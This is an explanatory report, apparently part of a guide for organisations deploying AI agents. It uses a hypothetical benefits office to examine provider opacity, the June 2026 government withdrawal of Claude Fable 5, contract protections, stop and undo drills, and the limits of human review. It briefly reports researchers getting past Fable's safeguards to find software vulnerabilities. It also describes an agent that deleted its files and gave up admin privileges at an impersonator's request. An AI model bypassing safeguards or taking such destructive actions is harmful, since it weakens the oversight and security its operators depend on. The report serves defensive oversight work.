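Better verification is technically possible. The host Replicate identifies each model version by a content hash, a code computed from its files, so a customer can later confirm that the files are identical to the ones it tested. The other hosts offer nothing equivalent. Six of the seven hosts met three of Abraham and Bucknall's four criteria, and Fireworks AI met two. Only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs each model, which can affect the model's answers.

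Contracts may make it harder for customers to run their own checks. Six of the nine providers either restrict benchmarking or forbid competitive uses in terms broad enough to discourage it. It would be sensible for a benefits office to get written permission before testing its own agent, even though it is not competing with anyone.

The study measured what providers disclose, so it cannot show how often silent updates happen or how much harm they do. Another rater might have scored some questions differently. The scores are based on public evidence, so they leave out anything providers tell large customers privately, and a low score does not prove bad conduct. The finding that no provider offers outside verification is better supported than the rankings, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples. A deployer without better evidence from its own provider should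 assume that the model could change without its knowledge, pin a version where it can, and rerun a fixed set of test cases to detect changes.

### Losing access to a model

Retirement is the most predictable way to lose access to a model. Providers withdraw old versions as they release new ones, so even a pinned version eventually becomes unavailable. A deployer can look up the minimum notice period and schedule tests of the replacement before losing the old version.

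Outages come without notice but are often short. For 42 minutes on 17 June 2026, an unusual number of requests to Claude Opus 4.8 failed, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). A benefits office could catch up after a gap like that by the end of the day.

A provider can also use its contract to cut off a customer or change the terms of access. In July 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause against building competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall note that press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. In July 2026 Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from ordinary subscriptions and charge for it through credits. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the change by several days after complaints.

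The fourth cause is a government order, against which neither the provider nor the customer may have any quick remedy.

### The June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model, but Fable was released for general use with strong safeguards, while Mythos went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get past Fable's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government learned of their report.

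On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A written order followed at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

The order, a letter from the Commerce Department, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The restriction covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. It complied with the order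 but argued that it was unjustified because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's other models kept working, so customers who could switch to one of them did not have to stop. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* reports that some automated systems stopped anyway. In it, Mayur Upadhyaya, who runs the monitoring company APIContext, describes a conversation with a cloud executive about customers whose automations had defaulted to the newest model and then stopped. The account is second-hand and gives no figures, but a program with no instructions for when its model becomes unavailable may stop without alerting anyone.

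Security teams lost a tool they had been using to find flaws in their own systems. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban.

Legion, an American legal software company and Anthropic customer, sued the US government on 23 June over losing access to Fable 5, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion employs Canadian nationals who work as developers from Canada. It claimed in its complaint that it had a "contractual right and license" to use the model and that the model was integral to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion did not blame Anthropic, which it said had acted only on government orders, according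 to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

Access returned in stages. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Customers who used Fable through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft waited longer than those who used Anthropic's own services.

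The restored service did not behave exactly as before. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, and the service passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic announced the change and notifies users when a request is passed on, but a customer who had tested Fable on 10 June could no longer rely on those results for coding work.

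### What a contract can secure

Standard contracts give customers little protection if a government order interrupts the service. *Chat Ts&Cs* (Michels, Millard and abou Farhat, 2026) surveys 20 standard contracts for generative AI services, from 13 providers according to SCL's *Chat Ts&Cs* (2026). Bristows uses the survey to explain who bears the risk of a government order. Many providers reserve the right to suspend the service where the law requires it, and to end the contract at any time. They often treat a government order as force majeure, an event beyond their control that excuses them from providing the service, though the customer usually still has to pay.

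Bristows says that customers can negotiate better terms if the deal is large or strategically important enough. A deployer with that much bargaining power could ask for:

- notice of retirement, suspension and changes to the model, its filters or its hidden instructions, sent to a named person;
- a fixed version that stays available until a stated date, with time to test its replacement;
- logs that show which version answered each request, in a form the deployer can keep;
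- a right to audit the service, or to have an independent specialist do so, and to run its own tests;
- help with leaving, including the return and deletion of data and a period when the old and new services run side by side;
- a lower fee if the provider substitutes a weaker model, and the right to leave without penalty if the agreed model becomes unavailable.

A smaller customer may have to accept the standard terms, but it can still choose a provider whose terms already include some of these protections. It should also make sure staff use the organisation's account. Marks & Clerk, a law firm, warns that business and consumer terms can differ dramatically, so an employee who uses a personal account may weaken the organisation's rights.

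No contract can oblige a provider to break the law. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and lost access anyway. A contract can promise compensation, but a refund would not help the benefits office decide its waiting cases. If a provider promises to keep a version fixed, the customer still needs a way to check that it has. Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts. A single office cannot do that, so it has to plan for losing the model. In June 2026 customers had a few hours' notice at most. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) suggests asking what would happen to essential work if a model disappeared with 48 hours' notice or less.

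### The benefits office's map

Suppose the benefits office keeps its case files and the agent's software on its own machines, and reaches the provider's hosted model over the internet on standard terms. Its map might look like this:

| Layer | Who can see it? | Who can change it? | Who can stop it? | Who can restore it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The office; the provider sees what the agent sends | The office, except for the provider's copies | The office can stop sending data but cannot recall it | The office, from its backups |
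| Model | The provider; the office sees only the version name and the answers | The provider | The office can stop using it; the provider or a government can withdraw it | The provider, if the law allows |
| Computers running the model | The provider | The provider | The provider | The provider |
| Prompts, outputs and tools | The office sees its own; the provider sees its hidden instructions and filters | The office and the provider, each for its own part | The office can cut the agent off from the payment system | The office, if it has kept earlier versions |

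The office has the least control over restoring the model and the computers that run it, because only the provider can do either. The withdrawal of Fable 5 lasted 12 working days. At 1,000 cases a day, a withdrawal of that length would leave the office with 12,000 cases to decide some other way. If it had kept only enough caseworkers to handle 250 cases a day, they would clear 3,000 and leave a backlog of 9,000. Before it moves the work to the agent, the office therefore has to decide how many trained caseworkers to keep.

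A second model could reduce the backlog, but the office would have to test it in advance, because the 4% error rate from the trials applies only to the model used in them. A backup from the same provider would have worked on 12 June, when Anthropic's older models stayed available, but would not help if the provider closed the office's account. A downloaded model would stay available in both cases, if the office could hire people to run it.

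The office can make some improvements without the provider's agreement. If the provider offers a pinned version of the model, the office can specify that version instead of a general model name. It can also record the model version with every decision and set the agent to pause and alert a supervisor when the model is unavailable or a different one responds.

The office's strongest control is over the payment system, where it can cut off the agent's access without asking anyone, even if the provider is unreachable. But decisions already in a queue might still go out, so the office has to test the cut-off before relying on it.

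## Testing whether the system can be observed, corrected and stopped

The benefits office's map lists the controls it believes it has, and testing shows whether they work. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he retained. Where a stop had been possible, cases involving agents mostly lacked the technical means to stop them, not the authority. Collections of incidents may make stops look rarer than they are, because a system that someone stops in time may do no harm worth reporting.

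### Verification and validation

Verification checks a system against its specification, while validation checks whether it meets the needs of the people and organisations that use it. ISO/IEC's draft *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2025) makes this distinction, and ISO/IEC's controllability specification treats the two as separate processes with separate written results.

Suppose the benefits agent's specification says that the pause button must work within ten seconds. A button that pauses the agent in four seconds passes verification, but it still fails validation if the only person allowed to press it goes home at 16:00 and the agent works until 18:00.

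In 2013 a motor fault filled a London Underground carriage with smoke at Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked as designed, according to Perez, so an engineer who checked it only against its specification would have passed it. But nobody told the passengers that the alarm had got through, and the doors stayed shut. About thirteen people, some of them children, climbed out onto the track.

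Each test should also measure what ISO/IEC call the cost of control, which for the office includes staff time and late payments. If pausing the agent for an hour makes 100 people's payments late, a supervisor who is unsure whether something is wrong may hesitate to pause it.

### The seven tests

The office can run the first six tests on copies of old cases, with the agent connected to a copy of the payment system. The order of the tests matters because staff cannot tell whether the pause button worked unless they can recognise a paused agent.

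1. List the system's safe and unsafe states.
2. Put the system into each state and check that staff recognise it.
3. Use every control point.
4. Hand a case to a person and back.
5. Stop the system in the middle of a task.
6. Undo its last actions.
7. Run the fallback for a day.

The list of states might begin like this:

| State | Safe? | What staff should see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
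| Waiting for documents | Yes, until the next payment is due | The date when the wait began | Decide the case by hand |
| Decision drafted | Yes | The draft and the reasons for it | Edit or reject it |
| Paused | Yes, for a few hours | The time of the pause and the number of cases waiting | Resume, or start the fallback |
| Stopping payments at three times the normal rate | No | An alert with the affected cases | Pause the agent and hold its decisions |
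| Running on an unfamiliar model version | No, because it is uncertain | A version name that differs from the tested one | Pause the agent |
| Disconnected from the console but still issuing decisions | No, it is out of control | No signal for one minute | Cut off its access to the payment system |

ISO/IEC also sort a system's states by whether it is operating as specified. An agent can operate as specified and still be unsafe, for instance if it correctly applies the old version of an eligibility rule that changed last week.

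In the second test, a colleague puts the agent into one of these states without telling the supervisor which, and times how long the supervisor takes to name it. An alert on the screen is not enough, because the supervisor may attribute it to the wrong cause. The control room at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, received several alarms before a gas release killed four workers in 2014. The official investigation, which Perez cites, found that staff had blamed the high pressure on a common, long-standing problem.

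In the third test, the people who will be on duty use each control point without help from the engineers who built it. They should also check that nobody else can use the control points. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

Some control points should work regardless of what the model does. As Perez explains, a model only produces a request to send an email or change a record, and ordinary software carries it out. The office can therefore halt the agent by revoking its password or closing its connection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, with steps that range from slowing it down to shutting it off. It leaves deployers to decide when to use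 each step. The office might slow the agent when it stops payments at one and a half times the normal rate, pause it at twice the normal rate and shut it off at three times.

To test the handover, a caseworker takes a case from the agent, corrects the claimant's income and gives the case back. The office then checks whether the agent recalculates the payment. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) describes a failed attempt in which the user changed the starting point while an agent was comparing walking and driving times on a map website. The old starting point stayed in the form, so the agent's answer was for the wrong journey. An agent may acknowledge a correction without acting on it, so the office has to check the payment record as well as the reply.

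Handovers also take staff time. If a caseworker needs 15 minutes to read a file before taking over, 40 cases handed over at once need ten hours of reading.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) offers a useful design for testing whether an agent stops mid-task. The researchers gave an agent a routine server check and sent a halt after its first or second command. The agent passed if it issued no commands after the halt. They also ran the task without a halt to confirm that the agent would otherwise have finished it, because an agent that had crashed might seem to have obeyed.

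The office could halt its agent after it reads a file, after it drafts a decision and after it sends a letter. The office should then count any later actions in the logs of the payment and mail systems, which are stronger evidence than the agent's own message that it has stopped. If the agent passes work to other software, the halt has to stop that work too. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends tracking every task that an agent delegates and having a safe procedure for resuming. Restarting the agent should not cause any claimant to receive a duplicate letter or miss one.

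To test the undo function, the office reverses the agent's last 50 decisions and compares every affected record with a copy made before the agent acted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns responsibility for reversing an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment where it runs, which may be the deployer, the platform provider or both. The benefits office runs the agent's software and the payment system, so it is responsible for most of this work. It can restore database entries, but some actions, such as mailing a letter, can't be undone, and these are good places for an approval step.

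The last test is to work for a day without the AI system, using only the fallback staff. NIST's *Manage*, a guidance document from the US standards agency, advises organisations to plan for backup systems and to check their contingency plans for essential AI from other companies. The document is due for revision. The office should give a full day's 1,000 cases to only the caseworkers who will remain after the launch, while their colleagues stand by to finish the rest. An ordinary day before the launch would not test the fallback, because the full staff still decides every case. If the smaller team decides 250 cases, the shortfall is 750 a day. The office should also check whether the team's error rate stays near the usual 2% under pressure. A one-day test cannot show whether the team could keep going for 12 working days, the length of time Fable 5 was unavailable.

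### The timing condition

A control prevents harm only if people can use it in time:

time to detect + time to understand + time to act < time to harm

Manheim and Homewood similarly argue that live oversight is possible only when the supervisor understands the system and can step in before a wrong decision causes problems.

Suppose the agent wrongly stops a payment at 17:00 on Monday. The decision enters the payment run at 18:00, so the time to harm is one hour. On average, a reviewer finishes checking a decision 26 hours after the agent makes it, which would be 19:00 on Tuesday, 25 hours too late. A faster pause button would not help, because the delay comes before anyone has a reason to press it.

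The office can create the missing control point by holding each decision for 48 hours before it can enter a payment run. During the hold, the reviewer could cancel the decision before it affected any payment. Monday's decision would leave the hold at 17:00 on Wednesday and take effect an hour later. The average review would finish 22 hours before the hold ended.

However, the average doesn't show how many reviews are slow. If 5% take longer than 48 hours, 50 of each day's 1,000 decisions will leave the hold unchecked. The office therefore needs a rule for decisions that nobody has reviewed in time. Perez found a cautious one in the Metropolitan Railway's rule book of 1898. A driver who ran over a small explosive warning charge on the track had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. By the same logic, an unreviewed decision to stop a payment should stay on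 hold while the claimant continues to receive money.

The hold means that some people who are entitled to money would get it two days late. With 1,000 new decisions a day, about 2,000 would be waiting at any time. The office can reduce these delays by holding only decisions to stop a payment. It will then pay some people who are not entitled, but it can try to recover that money later.

A 48-hour hold also doesn't catch errors that surface after it ends. Manheim and Homewood note that organisations sometimes detect errors only after a long delay. The hold helps only if the reviewer can recognise the mistake from the file, and reviewers often miss mistakes.

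### What 300 successful stop drills prove

Suppose the office stops the agent 300 times in tests and the stop works every time. The office can then be 95% confident only that the stop's true failure rate is no more than about 1%. If the stop failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and the chance would be smaller at any higher failure rate.

The rule of three, a shortcut that divides three by the number of trials when none has failed, gives nearly the same answer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to tests for harmful outputs, where the failure rate could still be as high as 0.57% after 520 prompts without a failure. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence takes almost 3,000 trials. A stop that fails once in 1,000 attempts would pass all 300 of the office's drills about 74% of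 the time.

Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how often the office needs to stop the system. The stop would fail about once every eight years if used once a month, but about once every ten days if used ten times a day.

The office should set its limit before the drills begin. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, counts a result as "Supported" only if the cautious end of the estimate meets the limit, "Refuted" if the observed rate itself misses it, and "Unresolved" if the observed rate meets the limit but the cautious end does not. If the office requires a failure rate below 0.5%, 300 drills without a failure would leave the result unresolved, and it would need about 600. A single failure in 300 drills would raise the cautious end of the estimate to about 1.6%.

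These calculations assume that the drills are independent. If one person presses the same button 300 times on a quiet afternoon, the office learns little about a busy morning with a slow network. The office should vary the time of day, the workload, the stage of the case and the person who orders the stop.

Independence also matters when the office relies on a second control. If the pause button and the payment cut-off each fail 1% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail together once in 10,000 attempts. *R-BED* requires evidence for that assumption, such as separate code, suppliers and causes of failure. If both controls depend on the office's network, one network fault can disable both.

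### Watching an external model with 500 fixed cases

The agent's decisions can become worse than they were in the trials if the provider updates its model without notice, and the stop drills would not detect this. To check for it, the office can choose 500 old cases, have experienced caseworkers agree on the right decision for each, and run the same cases through the agent every week.

At a 4% error rate, the office should expect 500 × 0.04 = 20 errors. The number will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 4.4. If the error rate doubles, the office should see about 40 errors, which is more than four standard deviations above normal, so a single run is enough to show the change. But if the rate rises to 5%, the office should see about 25 errors, which is only about one standard deviation above normal. An unchanged agent would make at least that many in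 roughly 15% of runs, so the office could miss the rise, although it would mean ten more wrong decisions a day.

The office has to choose how many errors will trigger an investigation. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this kind of choice as a balance between false alarms and missed changes. With a threshold of 30 errors, the balance would be:

| True error rate | Expected errors in 500 cases | Chance of 30 or more errors in one run |
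|---|---|---|
| 4% (no change) | 20 | About 2% |
| 5% | 25 | About 18% |
| 8% | 40 | About 96% |

With weekly runs, the office would investigate a false alarm about once a year. Even if it accepted a false alarm in 5% of runs, it would need about 2,600 cases to have an 80% chance of catching a rise from 4% to 5% in one run.

The calculation treats every case as equally likely to go wrong. A few hard cases may cause most of the errors, so an unchanged model's results on the same 500 cases would vary less than the formula suggests. The office can measure this variation by running the set several times before the launch. It should also compare the answers case by case. If ten decisions that were always right turn wrong and ten others turn right, the number of errors stays the same but the model has probably changed.

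A weekly run adds 500 cases to the agent's usual 5,000, increasing its work by 10%. If the error rate doubled just after a run, the agent could still make up to 200 extra wrong decisions before the next one.

A cheaper check for changes can run more often. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to hosted models every hour and recorded the probabilities each model gave to the most likely first pieces of its reply. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggested that something had changed. At the prices they used, a year of hourly checks on one model cost 14 cents, compared with $332 for asking 100 multiple-choice algebra questions every hour. In laboratory tests, the cheaper method was also better at detecting small changes.

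Over more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes across 189 services. They could not confirm any, because two of the providers they contacted did not reply and two others declined to give details. Only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, returned the probabilities that their method needs. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only ordinary replies to a fixed set of prompts.

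Neither alarm can detect whether the office's benefit decisions have become worse. The office could use one of them every hour, and run its 500 cases once a week and whenever the alarm goes off.

### How tests can mislead

Tests often take place in easier conditions than real work. Old case files may be complete when new ones are not, and staff who expect a drill are ready to act. In February 2026 an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man by his clothing. For more than 20 minutes riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, it was stopped within about two minutes, according to Perez. Two incidents cannot prove that the campaign led to the faster response, but testing the button alone would not have revealed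 that riders might fail to press it. The office should hold some drills without warning, on its busiest days and with incomplete files.

A test result applies to the version the office tested. ISO/IEC warn that software updates and new data can alter the conditions of an earlier analysis. A change in how people use the system can do the same. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that pulls over and waits for instructions when something goes wrong. That works if someone is there to notice, but not if the car is making deliveries with nobody inside. If the office lets the agent work overnight, it has to repeat the tests with the night staff. When the eligibility rules change, it also has to correct the answers to its 500 cases.

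Shutting a system down can also leave it in a dangerous state, even when the shutdown works. In July 2013, a freight train carrying crude oil was parked overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. A fire broke out in the locomotive, and firefighters shut down the engine, following the railway's instructions. But the engine had been supplying air to the brakes, and the engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train without them. The train rolled into the town, where it derailed and caught fire, killing 47 people.

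An agent that stops halfway through a task can leave behind scheduled jobs and instructions it has already sent. Suppose the benefits agent changes a claimant's payment by cancelling the old one and then creating a new one. If a supervisor halts it between the two steps, the claimant gets no payment. A drill that only counts actions after the halt would record this as a success. The office should inspect every open case after a stop, and check again the next morning for anything that ran overnight.

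## Whether human involvement can make up for missing control

When tests show that a control is missing, an organisation may try to make up for it by involving a person. If the benefits office cannot prevent the agent's errors, for example, it might ask caseworkers to check the agent's decisions. Whether this works depends on which control is missing. A caseworker can stop a wrong decision before it takes effect, but cannot bring back a model that the provider has withdrawn.

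### What a reviewer can and cannot replace

A reviewer needs three things to block a wrong decision:

- a control point, such as an approval step that holds the decision until someone releases it;
- enough time to find the error and act before it does harm;
- independent evidence, meaning information about the case that does not come from the agent.

The reviewer's need for evidence independent of the agent is easy to overlook. Suppose the agent misreads a monthly wage of €900 on a payslip as €9,000 and drafts a decision to stop the payment. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary will probably approve the decision, because nobody with that income would qualify. The reviewer could see the mistake by opening the payslip.

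| What the office lacks | Can a person make up for it? | What a person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic check that catches wrong decisions | Often, with an approval step, time and independent evidence | Correct or reject the decision |
| A way to undo a decision | Only beforehand | Block the decision, or repay the money later |
| A way to stop the agent | No | Watch the agent and call someone who can cut off its access |
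| A model that the provider or a government has withdrawn | No | Decide cases by hand |
| The earlier behaviour of a model that the provider has changed | No | Notice the change and stop using the model |
| Control over data that the provider already holds | No | Stop sending data and ask the provider to delete its copies |

Caseworkers who decide cases by hand when the model is unavailable are replacing the agent rather than controlling it. The office cannot assume its reviewers will be ready to do this. Manheim and Homewood list loss of skill among the ways human control fails, and someone who has spent a year approving drafts may be slow to decide a case from scratch.

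### Three views of human review

Many policies treat human review as sufficient. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States, from the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence to new state laws. Organisations that build agents also rely on people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. Human review is attractive because a person can consider circumstances that the software ignores and can answer for the result, but neither helps a claimant if the reviewer doesn't notice that the decision is wrong.

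Others doubt that review can ever work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which the EDPS quotes. An organisation automates a job because the machine does it better than a person, and then asks a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Her argument is strongest for systems that are too fast or too complex for anyone to follow, and weaker at the benefits office, where caseworkers make half as many errors as the agent. They could catch most of its mistakes by deciding every case again from the original documents, but then the agent would save hardly any work.

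*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies and comes close to Bainbridge's view. Some of the policies restricted decisions made solely by software, some stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human input. Green found little evidence that people could do what the policies expected. He also argued that the policies made faulty algorithms look acceptable and helped agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm. His evidence predates today's AI agents, but a reviewer's signature can still make a faulty system look acceptable.

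Between these views is the position that review works under certain conditions. Manheim and Homewood think a human in the loop can control a system if its designers plan for this and can explain why it will work in that setting. They do not accept the mere presence of a reviewer as evidence of meaningful supervision. The EDPS uses four conditions that Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024:

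- The system gives the reviewer a way to intervene and override its decisions.
- The reviewer has the information needed to understand and evaluate those decisions.
- The reviewer is really able to override the system when appropriate.
- The reviewer's intentions fit the role, so that they are trying to protect the people affected.

Sterz and colleagues call these four conditions necessary. An office could meet all of them and still miss many errors, so it also needs to know how often its reviewers catch errors.

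### How often people catch AI errors

People tend to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, which is known as automation bias. Much of the recent evidence of this bias comes from medicine.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each then diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors in the suggestions for three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose suggestions had no errors. About 70% of the doctors consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

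The average may understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because three of the six cases in the group with errors still came with good advice. If the whole gap came from the other three, the doctors scored about 23 percentage points lower on those. But the trial was small, and no group worked without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice pushed their accuracy below its baseline. It also reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to check. This matters at the benefits office, where a caseworker can compare an income figure with a payslip in seconds but may need half an hour to work out whether two people count as one household.

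Experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

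A recent experiment outside medicine found much lower error rates. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%, but the cadets were no more likely to follow correct advice. The experiment tested whether people act on wrong information, but not whether they notice when a system leaves something out, as the benefits agent might if it overlooked a medical certificate.

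Effort also affects whether people correct a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so took extra work, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. If an office lets caseworkers approve a decision with one click but requires them to write a paragraph to reject it, it makes approval more likely. The office could instead ask for a short reason in both cases.

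Explanations from the system do not reliably solve the problem. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when they received a wrong recommendation with an easily understood explanation. A clear account of the rules would not help the benefits reviewer if the agent had applied them to the wrong income.

The office cannot apply the detection rates from these experiments to its own reviewers. In the two medical studies where the proportion of wrong suggestions is known, it was 30% to 50% once the errors began, whereas the benefits agent is wrong in 4% of cases. The EDPS warns that people become less vigilant when errors are rare, so the office's reviewers might miss a larger share of the errors. But they also know the benefit rules well and can look at the original documents.

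Little of the research concerns benefits. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) found that existing studies do not give concrete answers about which forms of oversight suit benefit decisions. It still recommends that agencies involve people in individual decisions and monitor whether this helps.

### Where review has helped

Reviewers can remove most serious errors when they know what the right answer should be. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This was probably because clinicians had been at the appointments and could compare the notes with what they remembered. Even so, reviewers found missing information harder to spot than wrong information, because an omission leaves nothing on the page to check.

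Green also notes a case that counts against his general conclusion. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child abuse and neglect used a tool that scored the risk to each child. The staff overrode many of the tool's wrong scores. They could also consult the report itself and the family's records.

Some reviewers check AI output more carefully than others. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British family doctors that included 141 users of AI note-taking tools, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. About 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documentation, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or less. These are the doctors' own estimates, and some tools may need fewer corrections. But the spread suggests that an office cannot assume all its reviewers are as careful as its best one.

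These results suggest that review can work, although the trials with wrong advice suggest it is not always enough. Both sets of evidence fit the view that review works only under certain conditions, so an organisation has to show that its own reviewers have those conditions.

### When the workplace discourages overrides

A reviewer may recognise an error and still let it through. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which received different levels of help. Advisers could override the algorithm, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

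Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, shows how performance targets can weaken human review. The scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and often issued debt notices when they differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. According to the EDPS, investigators found that many staff processed them without a proper check, partly because their targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

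Reviewers may also put their employer's interests before fairness even when no one tells them to. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI system. One version of the system aimed to reduce bias and another did not. The EDPS reports that participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to favour the company's interests.

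The benefits office could create the same problem by judging reviewers on how many cases they clear per hour, because a reviewer who approves everything would score best. The office could instead guarantee reviewers a minimum time for each case, tell them in writing that it will not penalise them for a reasonable override, and look into any team whose overrides suddenly stop.

### Calculating how many errors remain

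Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure of supervision for organisations that have no better one:

coverage × detection × remediation

For the benefits office, coverage is the share of decisions that someone reviews. Detection is the share of errors in those decisions that the reviewer notices, and remediation is the share of noticed errors that someone corrects. Multiplying the three gives the share of all errors that review removes.

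Suppose the agent makes 40 errors a day and the office reviews a random 25% of its decisions. Reviewers catch 60% of the errors in those decisions, and the office corrects 90% of the errors they catch. On average, the reviewed decisions contain ten errors, reviewers catch six, and the office corrects 5.4, so 34.6 remain each day. The rates in this example and in the table are assumptions, and the office would have to measure its own.

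| Situation | Errors a day | Coverage | Detection | Remediation | Corrected | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review a quarter of decisions | 40 | 25% | 60% | 90% | 5.4 | 34.6 |
| Review every decision | 40 | 100% | 60% | 90% | 21.6 | 18.4 |
| Review every decision; errors double | 80 | 100% | 60% | 90% | 43.2 | 36.8 |
| Review every decision; errors double and detection halves | 80 | 100% | 30% | 90% | 21.6 | 58.4 |

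At six minutes a case, reviewing all 1,000 cases each day takes 100 hours, which requires 15 reviewers working seven hours each. Reviewing a quarter of the cases takes 25 hours and four reviewers. The 11 additional reviewers needed to check every case would correct about 16 more errors a day.

The office also has to compare the result with the 20 errors a day its caseworkers make without the agent. Reviewing every decision leaves 18.4 errors a day, only slightly better. To get down to 20, the office would have to review about 93% of decisions, which takes 14 reviewers. If it planned to pay for the agent by employing fewer caseworkers, review might use up most of the saving.

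Even that comparison overstates the benefit of human review, because it assumes that reviewers never change a correct decision to a wrong one. The agent gets 960 of each day's decisions right. If reviewers wrongly overturned 1% of these, they would add almost ten errors, and the daily total would rise from 18.4 to 28.

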